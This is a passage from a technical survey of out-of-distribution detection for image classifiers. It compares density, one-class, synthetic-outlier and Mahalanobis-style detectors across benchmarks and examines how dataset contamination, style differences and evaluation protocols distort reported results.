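The SwinV2-B detector then let through 31.3% of NINCO instead of 58.2% and passed all 17 simple tests. Its false alarms also spread more evenly across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, affecting 728 of them, up from 634. An uneven spread would be a nuisance in traffic, where a detector could keep flagging one familiar type of vehicle while meeting its overall target of 5% false alarms.

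Relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more bell curve to the features of all normal samples together and subtracts the distance to that curve from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so features that are unusual for every class count for less.

### Reconstruction and density models

Other detectors learn what normal images look like without relying on a classifier. An autoencoder compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds an image x̂ from it. If it has trained only on normal images, it should rebuild foreign ones badly, so the error can serve as the score:

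s(x) = −‖x − x̂‖²

This fails if the network has learned to rebuild images in general. Li's group found this problem in a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Although the model was trained on ImageNet-1K, it often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately. It performed badly as a detector on those textures but reasonably well on the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist.

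Density models estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. A normalising flow does this with an invertible network f, which turns the image into a vector of the same length that should follow a simple bell curve p_z:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Flagging any image with a low p(x) seems natural, and *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this works.

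When trained on CIFAR-10, a flow called Glow gave SVHN's images of house numbers a far higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 images needed 3.46 bits per dimension and the SVHN images only 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. With 3,072 dimensions per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits. A detector using this likelihood would therefore readily accept the house numbers as normal. The same reversal occurred with clothing images as normal and handwritten digits as foreign, and with two other kinds of density model, but not when Glow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. Averaging five separately trained flows did not prevent the reversal.

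Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, because the other term was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be. But a flow whose volume term was the same for every image produced the same reversal. They then approximated the difference in average log-likelihood between a foreign dataset q and the normal dataset p, assuming that both have the same mean:

difference ≈ ½ Tr[ H (Σ_q − Σ_p) ]

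Here H is the curvature of the model's log-likelihood at that mean, and Σ_q and Σ_p describe how much the pixels vary in each dataset. For the flow with a constant volume term, the curvature is negative. SVHN's pixels vary less than CIFAR-10's in all three colour channels, so the product is positive and SVHN gets the higher likelihood. In the group's words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The approximation is crude, but it led to the correct prediction that moving pixels closer to mid-grey would raise an image's likelihood. Fog also greys a scene, so a density model of street images might assign a higher likelihood to a foggy street than to a clear one.

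Li's group makes a more general objection that applies even to a perfect density model. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which the normal density alone does not determine. In their example, normal and foreign data follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the normal data flags points far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of both groups, gives about 92.1% because it flags the points furthest to the right, and the foreign data lie to the right of the normal data.

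High density also differs from typicality. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions and unit variance, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it. A detector could flag inputs whose distance from the centre is unusual, including those that are too close. Li and colleagues reply that the result depends on what the detector measures, since the centre is atypical by this distance but typical by the average of its coordinates. Without foreign data, there is no obvious reason to prefer either measure.

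Other remedies compare the likelihood with that of a background model or combine several density models into one score. Training on real outliers also reduces the CIFAR-10 and SVHN problem, but then the detector no longer uses only normal samples. Rouzoumka's group drops the likelihood and treats a diffusion model as a source of features. It adds a little noise to the image, passes it through the network once, and summarises a few internal layers as D numbers hⱼ. It then compares them with their means μⱼ and variances vⱼ on normal data:

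s(x) = −(1/D) Σⱼ (hⱼ(x) − μⱼ)² / vⱼ

This is close to a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. In their tests on small images, it was competitive with methods that run the network many times. Zhang's group left generative detectors out of OpenOOD v1.5 because nobody had shown that they scale to ImageNet and they generally did worse than classifier-based detectors.

### One-class training and synthetic outliers

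One-class training treats all normal samples as a single group and needs no class labels. In a common version, a network learns to place the features of n normal images close to a fixed centre m:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − m‖²

The distance to m then measures how unusual a new image is. The network could satisfy this objective by mapping every image to m, which would make the detector useless, so designers restrict the network or give it another task. A simpler option is to fit one bell curve to the features of an already trained network without changing it.

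Both versions accept whatever the training set contains. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document detector with an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as foreign, but memos were among the documents used to train the network and fit the detector. After Balachandran removed them and retrained, the AUROC for memos rose to 91.1%. A driving detector would likewise accept kangaroos if its recordings of "ordinary traffic" included enough of them, and perhaps nobody has checked the millions of frames.

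Synthetic outliers are another way to do without foreign data. Outlier exposure trains a classifier f on normal images with their labels y, and on real auxiliary images x′ for which it should give every class the same share:

loss = E_normal[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_outlier[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, u is the uniform distribution over the K classes, and α sets the weight of the outliers. In 2017 Lee's group replaced the real auxiliary images with the output of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Lee's version also trains the generator to produce images for which the classifier's prediction is close to uniform, which pushes the generated images towards the edge of the normal data. Nitsch's group later used a GAN in a detector for road users.

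VOS, from Du's group, creates outliers as features rather than images. It fits a bell curve to the features of each class, draws points from it, and keeps the least likely ones as "virtual outliers". It then trains the network to separate their energy scores from those of normal samples. The group designed VOS for both object detectors and classifiers.

Artificial outliers help only if they lie where the foreign inputs will be, and virtual outliers also depend on the bell-curve assumption that Müller and Hein found inadequate. In OpenOOD v1.5, VOS performed about the same as the plain energy score. On CIFAR-10, it reached 87.7% for near OOD and 90.8% for far OOD, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% without virtual outliers. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the differences were below 0.2 points.

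Even a detector trained on real outliers can miss other kinds of outlier. Li's group trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unknown". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

### How the families compare

OpenOOD v1.5 tests many of these detectors on the same datasets. The table gives AUROC for near and far OOD, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. LogitNorm changes training so that the network can't become more confident just by making all its logits larger.

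| Detector | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | None | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy score | None | 87.6 / 91.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ASH | None | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Mahalanobis | None | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | None | 89.8 / 92.2 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | None | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
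| LogitNorm | None | 92.3 / 96.7 | 74.6 / 91.5 |
| VOS | Synthetic | 87.7 / 90.8 | Not tested |
| Outlier exposure | Real | 94.8 / 96.0 | Not tested |

No detector is best on every dataset. ASH is the best in the table on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Special training methods did well on the small datasets, while post hoc detectors did better on the large one. The softmax share, the oldest post hoc detector, is still within about two points of the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K.

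Real outliers helped most when they resembled the OOD test images. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% with the softmax share to 88.3%. Its auxiliary images and one of the two near-OOD datasets both came from ImageNet, but their classes differed. On far OOD in the 200-class ImageNet benchmark, outlier exposure scored 89.0%, slightly below the softmax share's 90.1%.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on images with covariate shift, which OpenOOD's standard tests do not measure. Li's group found that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on such images. A car's perception system trained this way could detect more unfamiliar objects, such as deer, but recognise fewer vehicles in fog.

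The low scores of the plain Mahalanobis detector partly reflect the networks in that benchmark. Müller and Hein's comparison covers 44 ImageNet networks of many types and averages FPR95 over the same five foreign datasets:

| Score | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Largest softmax share | 52.7% |
| Largest logit | 49.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
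| ViM | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

ViM adds to the energy score a measure of how much of the feature vector points in directions that are rare among normal samples. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector for 30 of the 44 networks. It worsened detection for three, including two whose feature lengths had not been a problem.

Later detectors build on this result. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much the distances to the different classes vary, and reports better results than earlier Mahalanobis detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) adopts Mahalanobis++ as its reference and adds a score for the path that an image's representation takes through the network. Pasarkar and Dieng measure instead how much a new feature vector would increase the variety within a class:

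Δ_c(x) = log V(class c with x added) − log V(class c)

V is the Vendi score, which is higher when the vectors in a set are less alike. The detector weights the increases in V by the classifier's predicted probabilities. In many of the paper's tests, it matched or beat the best existing detectors, even with access to only 1% of the training data.

It is less clear how much of this progress holds on a harder test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post hoc detectors on eight classifiers, using 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, although each carries one of their labels. The best combination used a relative version of Mahalanobis++ and a backbone pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, and it still accepted 64.4% of these pictures as in-distribution. Mahalanobis detectors came first on six of the eight classifiers,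 but by small margins.

### Whether a classifier's features can reveal novelty

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot close the gap, because training a classifier favors features that separate its known classes from each other, whether or not those features also separate them from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified well, then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely in feature space. The Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

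To see how much information about novelty the features contain, the group trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both normal and foreign features. They call the oracle's errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a curved boundary could separate groups that a linear one can't. Still, the oracle uses information that no detector built from normal samples has, and it did better than the detectors they tested.

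Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular foreign dataset. When the group used foreign data to choose how many principal directions of the feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist, because the best score depends on where the foreign objects lie. Euclidean distance is better for objects near point A and Mahalanobis distance for objects near point B, and normal samples alone can't show which case applies.

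Müller and Hein attribute the success of Mahalanobis++ to normalised features fitting the bell curve better. A result from Li's group complicates this explanation. They took the features of a ResNet-50 and deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariance matrix step by step towards one that treats all directions alike. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. Both results can be right, since Mahalanobis++ changes the features and Li's group changed the distance, but a better model of the normal data evidently does not guarantee a better detector.

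Balachandran largely supports the argument. In 19 settings free of the memo problem, a linear reader trained with foreign labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted without those labels matched it. Balachandran adds that some apparent failures come from badly built tests and disappear once the foreign class is removed from training. This probably doesn't explain the results of Li's group, because a check of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one, which Balachandran considers difficult, not contaminated.

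The argument rules out a guarantee, but many of these detectors still score far above chance on the standard pairs. Li's group recommends pretraining on many classes, because a network that has learned to tell more things apart has more features that can distinguish a new object. The largest backbone they tested, pretrained on web-scale data, still had an oracle error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Using such a backbone also doesn't meet the strictest sense of "normal samples only", because it is hard to tell which objects were missing from its pretraining data.

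## What else tells two datasets apart

Nearly every detector result so far comes from a test that labels images by the dataset they came from, so a detector does well if its scores differ between the two datasets for any reason. Suppose a developer trains on photographs of cars and tests against photographs of deer that were taken with another camera and compressed more heavily. A detector that responds only to compression would separate the two sets perfectly, but on the road it would accept a deer filmed by the first camera and flag a car filmed by the second.

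A high AUROC is therefore good evidence of novelty detection only if novelty is the main difference between the datasets. Often it isn't, because the foreign dataset contains known objects or its images look different for other reasons.

### Known objects in the foreign dataset

Contamination is the presence of ID objects in data that a test counts as OOD. It is especially likely when ImageNet-1K is the normal dataset, because its 1,000 classes cover so much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) took 400 random images from each of the foreign datasets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet-1K and searched them for objects from the 1,000 classes. In three of the datasets, more than half of the images they could judge contained such an object.

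Rozumnyi and colleagues later measured how much this affects the results. Using EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, they reported the best result among 21 detectors on each full dataset and on the images that remained after the inspection.

| Foreign dataset | Images with ID objects | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
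| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD datasets that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for ImageNet-1K, so the near-OOD test images for that benchmark include many that show known objects.

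Some of the contamination comes from overlapping class definitions. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". SSB includes rainbow lorikeets, and ImageNet-1K has a class for lorikeets. Other overlaps are incidental. For example, a "striped" texture may be the side of a zebra, and a photograph of a table knife may include a plate. Comparing the lists of classes would not reveal these incidental cases. Object-detection benchmarks have similar overlaps.

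A detector loses credit when it correctly recognises such an object. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet-1K class. A vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50, recognised the pole with high confidence, so the detector accepted the image and the test recorded an error. ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image. In another photograph, of a flying fox with oranges in the background, the transformer recognised the oranges. ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that the test again counted a correct rejection.

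The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of images that show known objects, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly foreign images that it accepts:

measured FPR95 = c × a + (1 − c) × f

For Places, c is about 0.595. A detector that accepted 95% of the images with known objects and rejected every truly foreign image would have a measured FPR95 of about 57%. The best result in the table is 25.3%, which is possible only if the detector rejected more than half of the images with known objects. Choosing the detector with the lowest FPR95 on Places therefore partly rewards missing known objects.

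Cleaning can also change how detectors compare. On each of the four datasets that Bitterwolf's group examined in detail, it helped the Mahalanobis detector more than it helped the largest softmax share, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between them. The cleaned figures in the table are probably somewhat too low, because the best score among 21 detectors on only 151 to 383 images is likely to be partly luck. Cleaning still lowered FPR95 on all 11 datasets that Rozumnyi's group compared.

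It is debatable whether the flying fox with the oranges should count as ID. Bitterwolf's group calls an image OOD only if it shows no known object, even in the background. By that rule, a deer in front of a parked car would be ID, although a driver would want a warning about the deer.

The group's own dataset, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), avoids the question by leaving such images out. The researchers chose 64 classes, inspected every image themselves and discarded doubtful ones. As they worked, the screen showed a network's five best guesses to remind them of the 1,000 known classes. They also excluded Sumatran orangutans, because "orangutan" is a keyword of an ImageNet-1K class, even though the class's Latin name covers only the Bornean species. They saw no way to automate this work, because a program that could find every known object would already solve the problem the dataset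 is meant to pose.

Some rankings changed on NINCO. With one vision transformer, ViM was the best detector on the older datasets, but on NINCO the Mahalanobis detector came first and the relative Mahalanobis detector rose from sixth to second. Contamination may not be the only reason, since NINCO also has different classes. Results also varied greatly between classes. The best combination of network and detector accepted 27.5% of foreign images on average, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels.

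### Cropping, style and colour

Two datasets can differ in resolution, resizing, compression, framing and camera even after known objects are removed. A detector fitted to foreign data can learn these differences directly, and detectors built only from normal samples also respond to them.

The small-image tests that Liang's group introduced offer a simple example, because they include cropped and shrunken versions of the same photographs. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested both versions with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and a Mahalanobis detector that they had adapted to need no foreign data for tuning. On pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, AUROC was 81.2% for the crops and 96.6% for the shrunken photographs, while FPR95 fell from 68.4% to 17.4%. The source and its kinds of scene were the same, but a crop shows a small patch of a scene and a shrunken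 photograph shows all of it, so framing and resizing may both have contributed to the difference.

Hsu and colleagues also varied class and style separately. They used DomainNet, which contains pictures of 345 kinds of object in several styles, and trained a classifier on photographs of the first 173 classes. Their own detector, DeConf-C, computes each logit as a quotient:

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

Here hᵢ measures how similar the features are to class i, and the group designed g to reflect how normal the input is. The score is the largest hᵢ. The table shows AUROC when the ID data are photographs of the known classes.

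| Images counted as OOD | Softmax share | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of known classes | 78.8% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| Quick drawings of new classes | 80.5% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

The last row resembles an ordinary cross-dataset test, since both the classes and the style are new. DeConf-C reached 97.4% there and 96.9% on known classes in the new style, so the new classes added only 0.5 percentage points. When only the classes changed, it fell to 69.8%, below the plain softmax share. A developer who chose a detector by the last row would have picked the wrong one for recognising new objects in photographs.

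Drawings are an extreme case, but foreign photographs can differ from normal ones too. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) reduced this difference by taking foreign images from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected and checked images the same way as for ImageNet-1K. They first removed every class above or below a known class in ImageNet's hierarchy. They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy treats them inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not above "cattle". Finally, they spent 26 hours looking for remaining overlaps, such as violas that people can hardly tell from violins. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images in 637 classes.

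Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors. OpenImage-O comes from a different photo collection. In the last column, the ID data are sketches of known classes and the foreign data come from ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
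|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

ASH beat the softmax share by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. Much of ASH's apparent advantage on OpenImage-O may therefore have come from the different source of the photographs, although the two datasets also contain different classes. All 13 networks tested were convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1K, so newer pretrained networks may behave differently.

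Every value in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually scored a photograph of an unknown object as more normal than a sketch of a known one. The newer scores did worse here than the softmax share.

Yang's group also ran seven detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no known classes, so every AUROC should be about 50%, and on ImageNet-OOD it was. But the detectors tended to flag blurred ImageNet pictures and to accept noisy ones as normal. Their scores therefore depend on some properties of an image even when the network has learned nothing about objects.

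Altering the normal images instead of the foreign ones has a similar result. In *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022) treated one class of CIFAR-10 as normal and the other nine as foreign, and scored images by their distance to the nearest normal training image in a pretrained network's feature space. With a ResNet-152, AUROC averaged 89.5% over the ten choices of normal class. They then added altered copies of the normal test images, which the detector should still accept. AUROC fell to 68.4% with rotated, flipped, cropped and recoloured copies, and to 70.5% with 19 kinds of corruption, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression.

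A large vision transformer lost much less, falling from 99.3% to 93.9% and 92.6%. Scaling every feature vector to length one, as Müller and Hein later did in Mahalanobis++, raised the ResNet-152 results on the altered images to 90.9% and 89.4%. CSI, a detector that trains with altered copies of normal images as examples of outliers, did worst. With aeroplanes as the normal class, its AUROC fell from 89.8% to 52.1% when the test included aeroplanes rotated by 90 degrees, as expected for a detector trained to reject altered images.

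Even the colour of a foreign object can affect detection. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested detectors on photographs of skin lesions with ink marks that were absent from the training images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Photographs with red and black ink might differ in other ways, so the group also recoloured another foreign object, the colour charts beside some lesions, and left the rest of each picture unchanged.

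Anthony and colleagues explain that this happens because differences in colour tend to lie along directions where the features of normal images already vary a lot, and Mahalanobis distance shrinks differences in those directions. A detector can therefore miss an object that looks very different from the training data, and a good result with red ink does not guarantee one with black ink.

### OOD images from the same dataset

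Taking the in-distribution and OOD images from the same dataset removes most differences in camera and processing. In a held-out-class test, a developer leaves some classes out of training and later uses images of those classes as OOD data. The first row of the DomainNet table shows such a test.

The choice of which classes to leave out can greatly affect the result. Hsu's group simply divided DomainNet by the classes' index numbers. Khazaie's experiment is an extreme version that leaves out nine classes each time. On unaltered images, its ResNet-152 detector reached 97.4% when trucks were the normal class but only 76.4% when cats were. A held-out-class result should therefore be averaged over several splits or come with a reason why one split suits the intended use.

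The left-out classes may also be too close to the known ones for the test to have a clear answer. Yang's group gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has learned to separate animals from vehicles in general, a cat is a slightly unusual animal. Whether the cat counts as a new class or as covariate shift depends on the boundary the network has learned, which can't be determined from the list of classes.

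The held-out-class test doesn't prevent contamination either. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet-1K's 50,000 validation images and found that a third of them need more than one label. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If a developer held out the mouse class, this picture would count as OOD even though it contains several known objects.

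For the relabelling, Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who worked through related groups of classes with suggestions from several models. The annotators found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 2,597 images belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi's group used those 2,597 images to build Fi-ImageNet-1k, a different kind of test.

An unassigned image is not necessarily foreign. The first annotators had marked 2,123 of the 2,597 only as "uncertain" and the other 474 as showing no ImageNet-1K class. Two new annotators therefore judged each image independently, using five kinds of evidence:

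- a description by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original label
- the known classes that another model ranked closest to the image
- the known classes that people often confuse with the original label

When the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and they kept a verdict only if all three agreed. An OOD image had to show an object they could name and no object from the 1,000 classes.

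Only 655 images passed, about a quarter of the total. Another 962 showed a known class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980. Even among the 474 images marked as having no ImageNet-1K class, 197 contained a known object. Even trained people who are looking for known objects find it hard to be sure that an image has none.

The 655 images show 522 different things. Many are closely related to the class on the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Others have stranger labels, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". The group used the 48,365 validation images that were neither foreign nor unresolved as the ID side of the test.

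With EVA02-L and the best detector for each dataset, FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The shared source alone probably doesn't explain this gap, because ImageNet-OOD also uses images from the ImageNet project. How the images were selected probably matters more. Every Fi-ImageNet-1k image had already passed a human check as a member of a known class, and 55% show a close relative of that class. ImageNet-OOD excludes animals and lookalikes, whereas 58% of Fi-ImageNet-1k images show animals. Fi-ImageNet-1k therefore tests detectors on images that closely resemble known classes, and a detector that fails on its tayras may still detect something less similar, such as a deer among cars.

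Some of these objects may not be new to the network. Volkov's group relabelled only the validation images. If the training images contain similar mistakes, the classifier learned from some tayras labelled "weasel", and accepting another tayra would be reasonable, as accepting Balachandran's memos was.

The ranking of detectors also changes between datasets. With EVA02-L, the best of the 21 detectors on ImageNet-OOD was NECO, a score that uses the geometry of the features. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, NECO accepted 71.8% of foreign images, slightly more than the plain softmax score (70.5%), while Mahalanobis++ accepted 65.0%.

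Small differences on this test mean little. If a detector accepts a share p of n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.65 and n = 655, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. The two best detectors differed by less than three points on each of the eight networks in the main comparison.

Rozumnyi's group found a larger reversal with vision-language models, which compare an image with written names. A detector can give such a model names of foreign things as well as the known classes, and flag images that match the foreign names better. The group tested two sets of foreign names, dictionary words chosen to be far from the known classes and lookalikes that GPT-5.4 suggested for each class. The table shows average FPR95 over eight models.

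| Foreign names | iNaturalist plants | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Distant dictionary words | 1.2% | 74.6% |
| Suggested lookalikes | 40.4% | 58.6% |

When the researchers supplied the correct names of the foreign objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k, FPR95 fell to 13.8%. The models could therefore tell most of these objects from the known classes, but a developer would have to know in advance which objects to name.

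### When a detector should notice the camera

It is sometimes useful for a detector to respond to blur, style or a new camera. Hsu's group argues that unfamiliar versions of known classes can cause silent failures just as new classes can, and wants a system to reject uncertain predictions in both cases. The ink marks that Anthony's group studied do not change the diagnosis, but they make the classifier less accurate. Hospital records don't list these marks, so they can only be detected from the image. Similarly, a car lying on its side is still a car, but it is useful for a detector to flag it.

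Tests that use only new classes would miss some of these failures, such as the Mahalanobis detector's trouble with single-coloured images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. Bitterwolf's group found that, on a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the softmax share rejected them all.

This is a good reason to test for covariate shift, but a detector's response to it is most useful when it coincides with the classifier's mistakes. Yang's group tested this by redefining OOD so that a detector had to accept every image the classifier labelled correctly and flag all others, including every image of a new class. The softmax share outperformed the eight other detectors in all five comparisons. When the known classes appeared as paintings, toys and other renditions, its AUROC was 76.1%, compared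 with 67.1% for ViM and 66.4% for the energy score. The newer scores responded more strongly to style but were worse at identifying the images the classifier got wrong.

A detector can improve on one definition and get worse on the other, as the largest logit did on ImageNet-OOD. It beat the softmax share by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but lost to it by 2.8 points at detecting errors. It ranked the new classes about the same as the softmax share did, but its scores were closer to normal for ImageNet-1K photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. That is an improvement if every photograph of a known class counts as ID, but a fault if the detector is supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes.

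A cross-dataset test can therefore be useful for covariate shift if its results separate style from class, as the DomainNet test does, but the detector's score still combines the two. Hsu's group notes that a model generally cannot distinguish an input with an unusual class from one with an unusual appearance, so a low score alone would not show whether a car had encountered a deer or a familiar vehicle in fog.

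## Whether a result on one pair of datasets carries over to another

A cross-dataset test measures how well a detector recognises one foreign dataset, but a car will meet objects that nobody collected for a test. Researchers have therefore checked whether results hold when the foreign or normal dataset changes. Often they don't, and performance can drop especially sharply if the detector was built using foreign images.

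### Adding a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argue that testing a detector on the same foreign dataset used to fit it overestimates its performance. For example, a network trained to separate cars from house numbers may respond only to digits and therefore accept a deer.

Their remedy, OD-test, uses three datasets:

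1. Train the method on a source dataset, which defines what is normal. For the softmax share, this means training a classifier.
2. Use new source images and a foreign validation dataset to choose whatever is still open, such as the threshold.
3. Measure accuracy on further source images and on a foreign target dataset that played no part in the first two steps.
4. Repeat this for all usable combinations of datasets and average the results.

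The researchers compared 308 triplets of source, validation and test datasets with 46 ordinary pairs. A network trained directly to separate the source dataset from the validation dataset was almost perfect when tested on the same two datasets. On a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68%. Guessing would give 50%, because normal and foreign images count equally.

The ordinary test tended to overstate accuracy more for methods that had more freedom to adapt to the validation dataset. ODIN, which has only a threshold and two other settings to choose, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

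These accuracies include errors from a threshold that suits the validation dataset but not the target, so they are not comparable with AUROC. The test is harsher than AUROC but closer to how a detector would be used on the road.

### Rankings that change from pair to pair

Detector rankings still vary from one pair of datasets to another when foreign images are kept out of fitting and tuning. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) formed 16 pairs from three normal and seven foreign datasets, with some datasets in both roles. They used the same type of network throughout. The Mahalanobis detector beat the softmax share on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, but no detector beat another on all 16.

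The results also depended on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the normal training images, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on only three pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. For a network with 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images.

Two artificial datasets in the plane show why neither kind of score can be better on every dataset. Each has two normal classes that a straight line separates perfectly. In one dataset, the foreign points lie far from both the line and all normal points. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the line, so it is more confident about every foreign point than about any normal one. The softmax share therefore has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of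 100%.

In the other dataset, the foreign points lie close to the line, next to a few stray normal points. The classifier is unsure about the foreign points, so the softmax share reaches 100%. The distance score falls to 32.5% because the foreign points are close to the stray normal ones, while many normal points are widely scattered.

The ranking of detectors can change even on a single pair of datasets. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Classification accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, but the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector against SVHN varied by 50 points. Depending on the seed, that detector could be the best or the worst of the seven tested.

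Scores computed from the logits varied less. Szyc and colleagues suggest that the seed strongly affects how a network arranges its features, even when the boundaries between its classes stay much the same. A lead of one or two points on a single trained network is therefore weak evidence that one feature-based detector is better than another.

### How much of a gain belongs to one dataset

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector's AUROC depends on having seen the foreign dataset used to test it. They split each foreign dataset into halves and compared two protocols:

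- **Within protocol:** fit the detector on normal images and half of the target foreign dataset, then test it on the other half.
- **Hold-out protocol:** fit the detector on the same normal images and on halves of all the other foreign datasets, then run the same test.

The within protocol catches a detector that has memorised particular images, because the test images are new. It doesn't catch one that has learned to recognise the dataset as a whole. Lee and Kang define inflation as the gap in AUROC, averaged over the target datasets:

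inflation = average over t of [AUROC_within(t) − AUROC_hold-out(t)]

They needed a reference that uses no foreign data, so they designed a score called VarRatio. It starts from the squared Mahalanobis distances d_c(x) to the classes, with features scaled to length one as in Mahalanobis++. With the sign set so that higher means more normal, the score is

s(x) = log Var_c d_c(x) − log min_c d_c(x)

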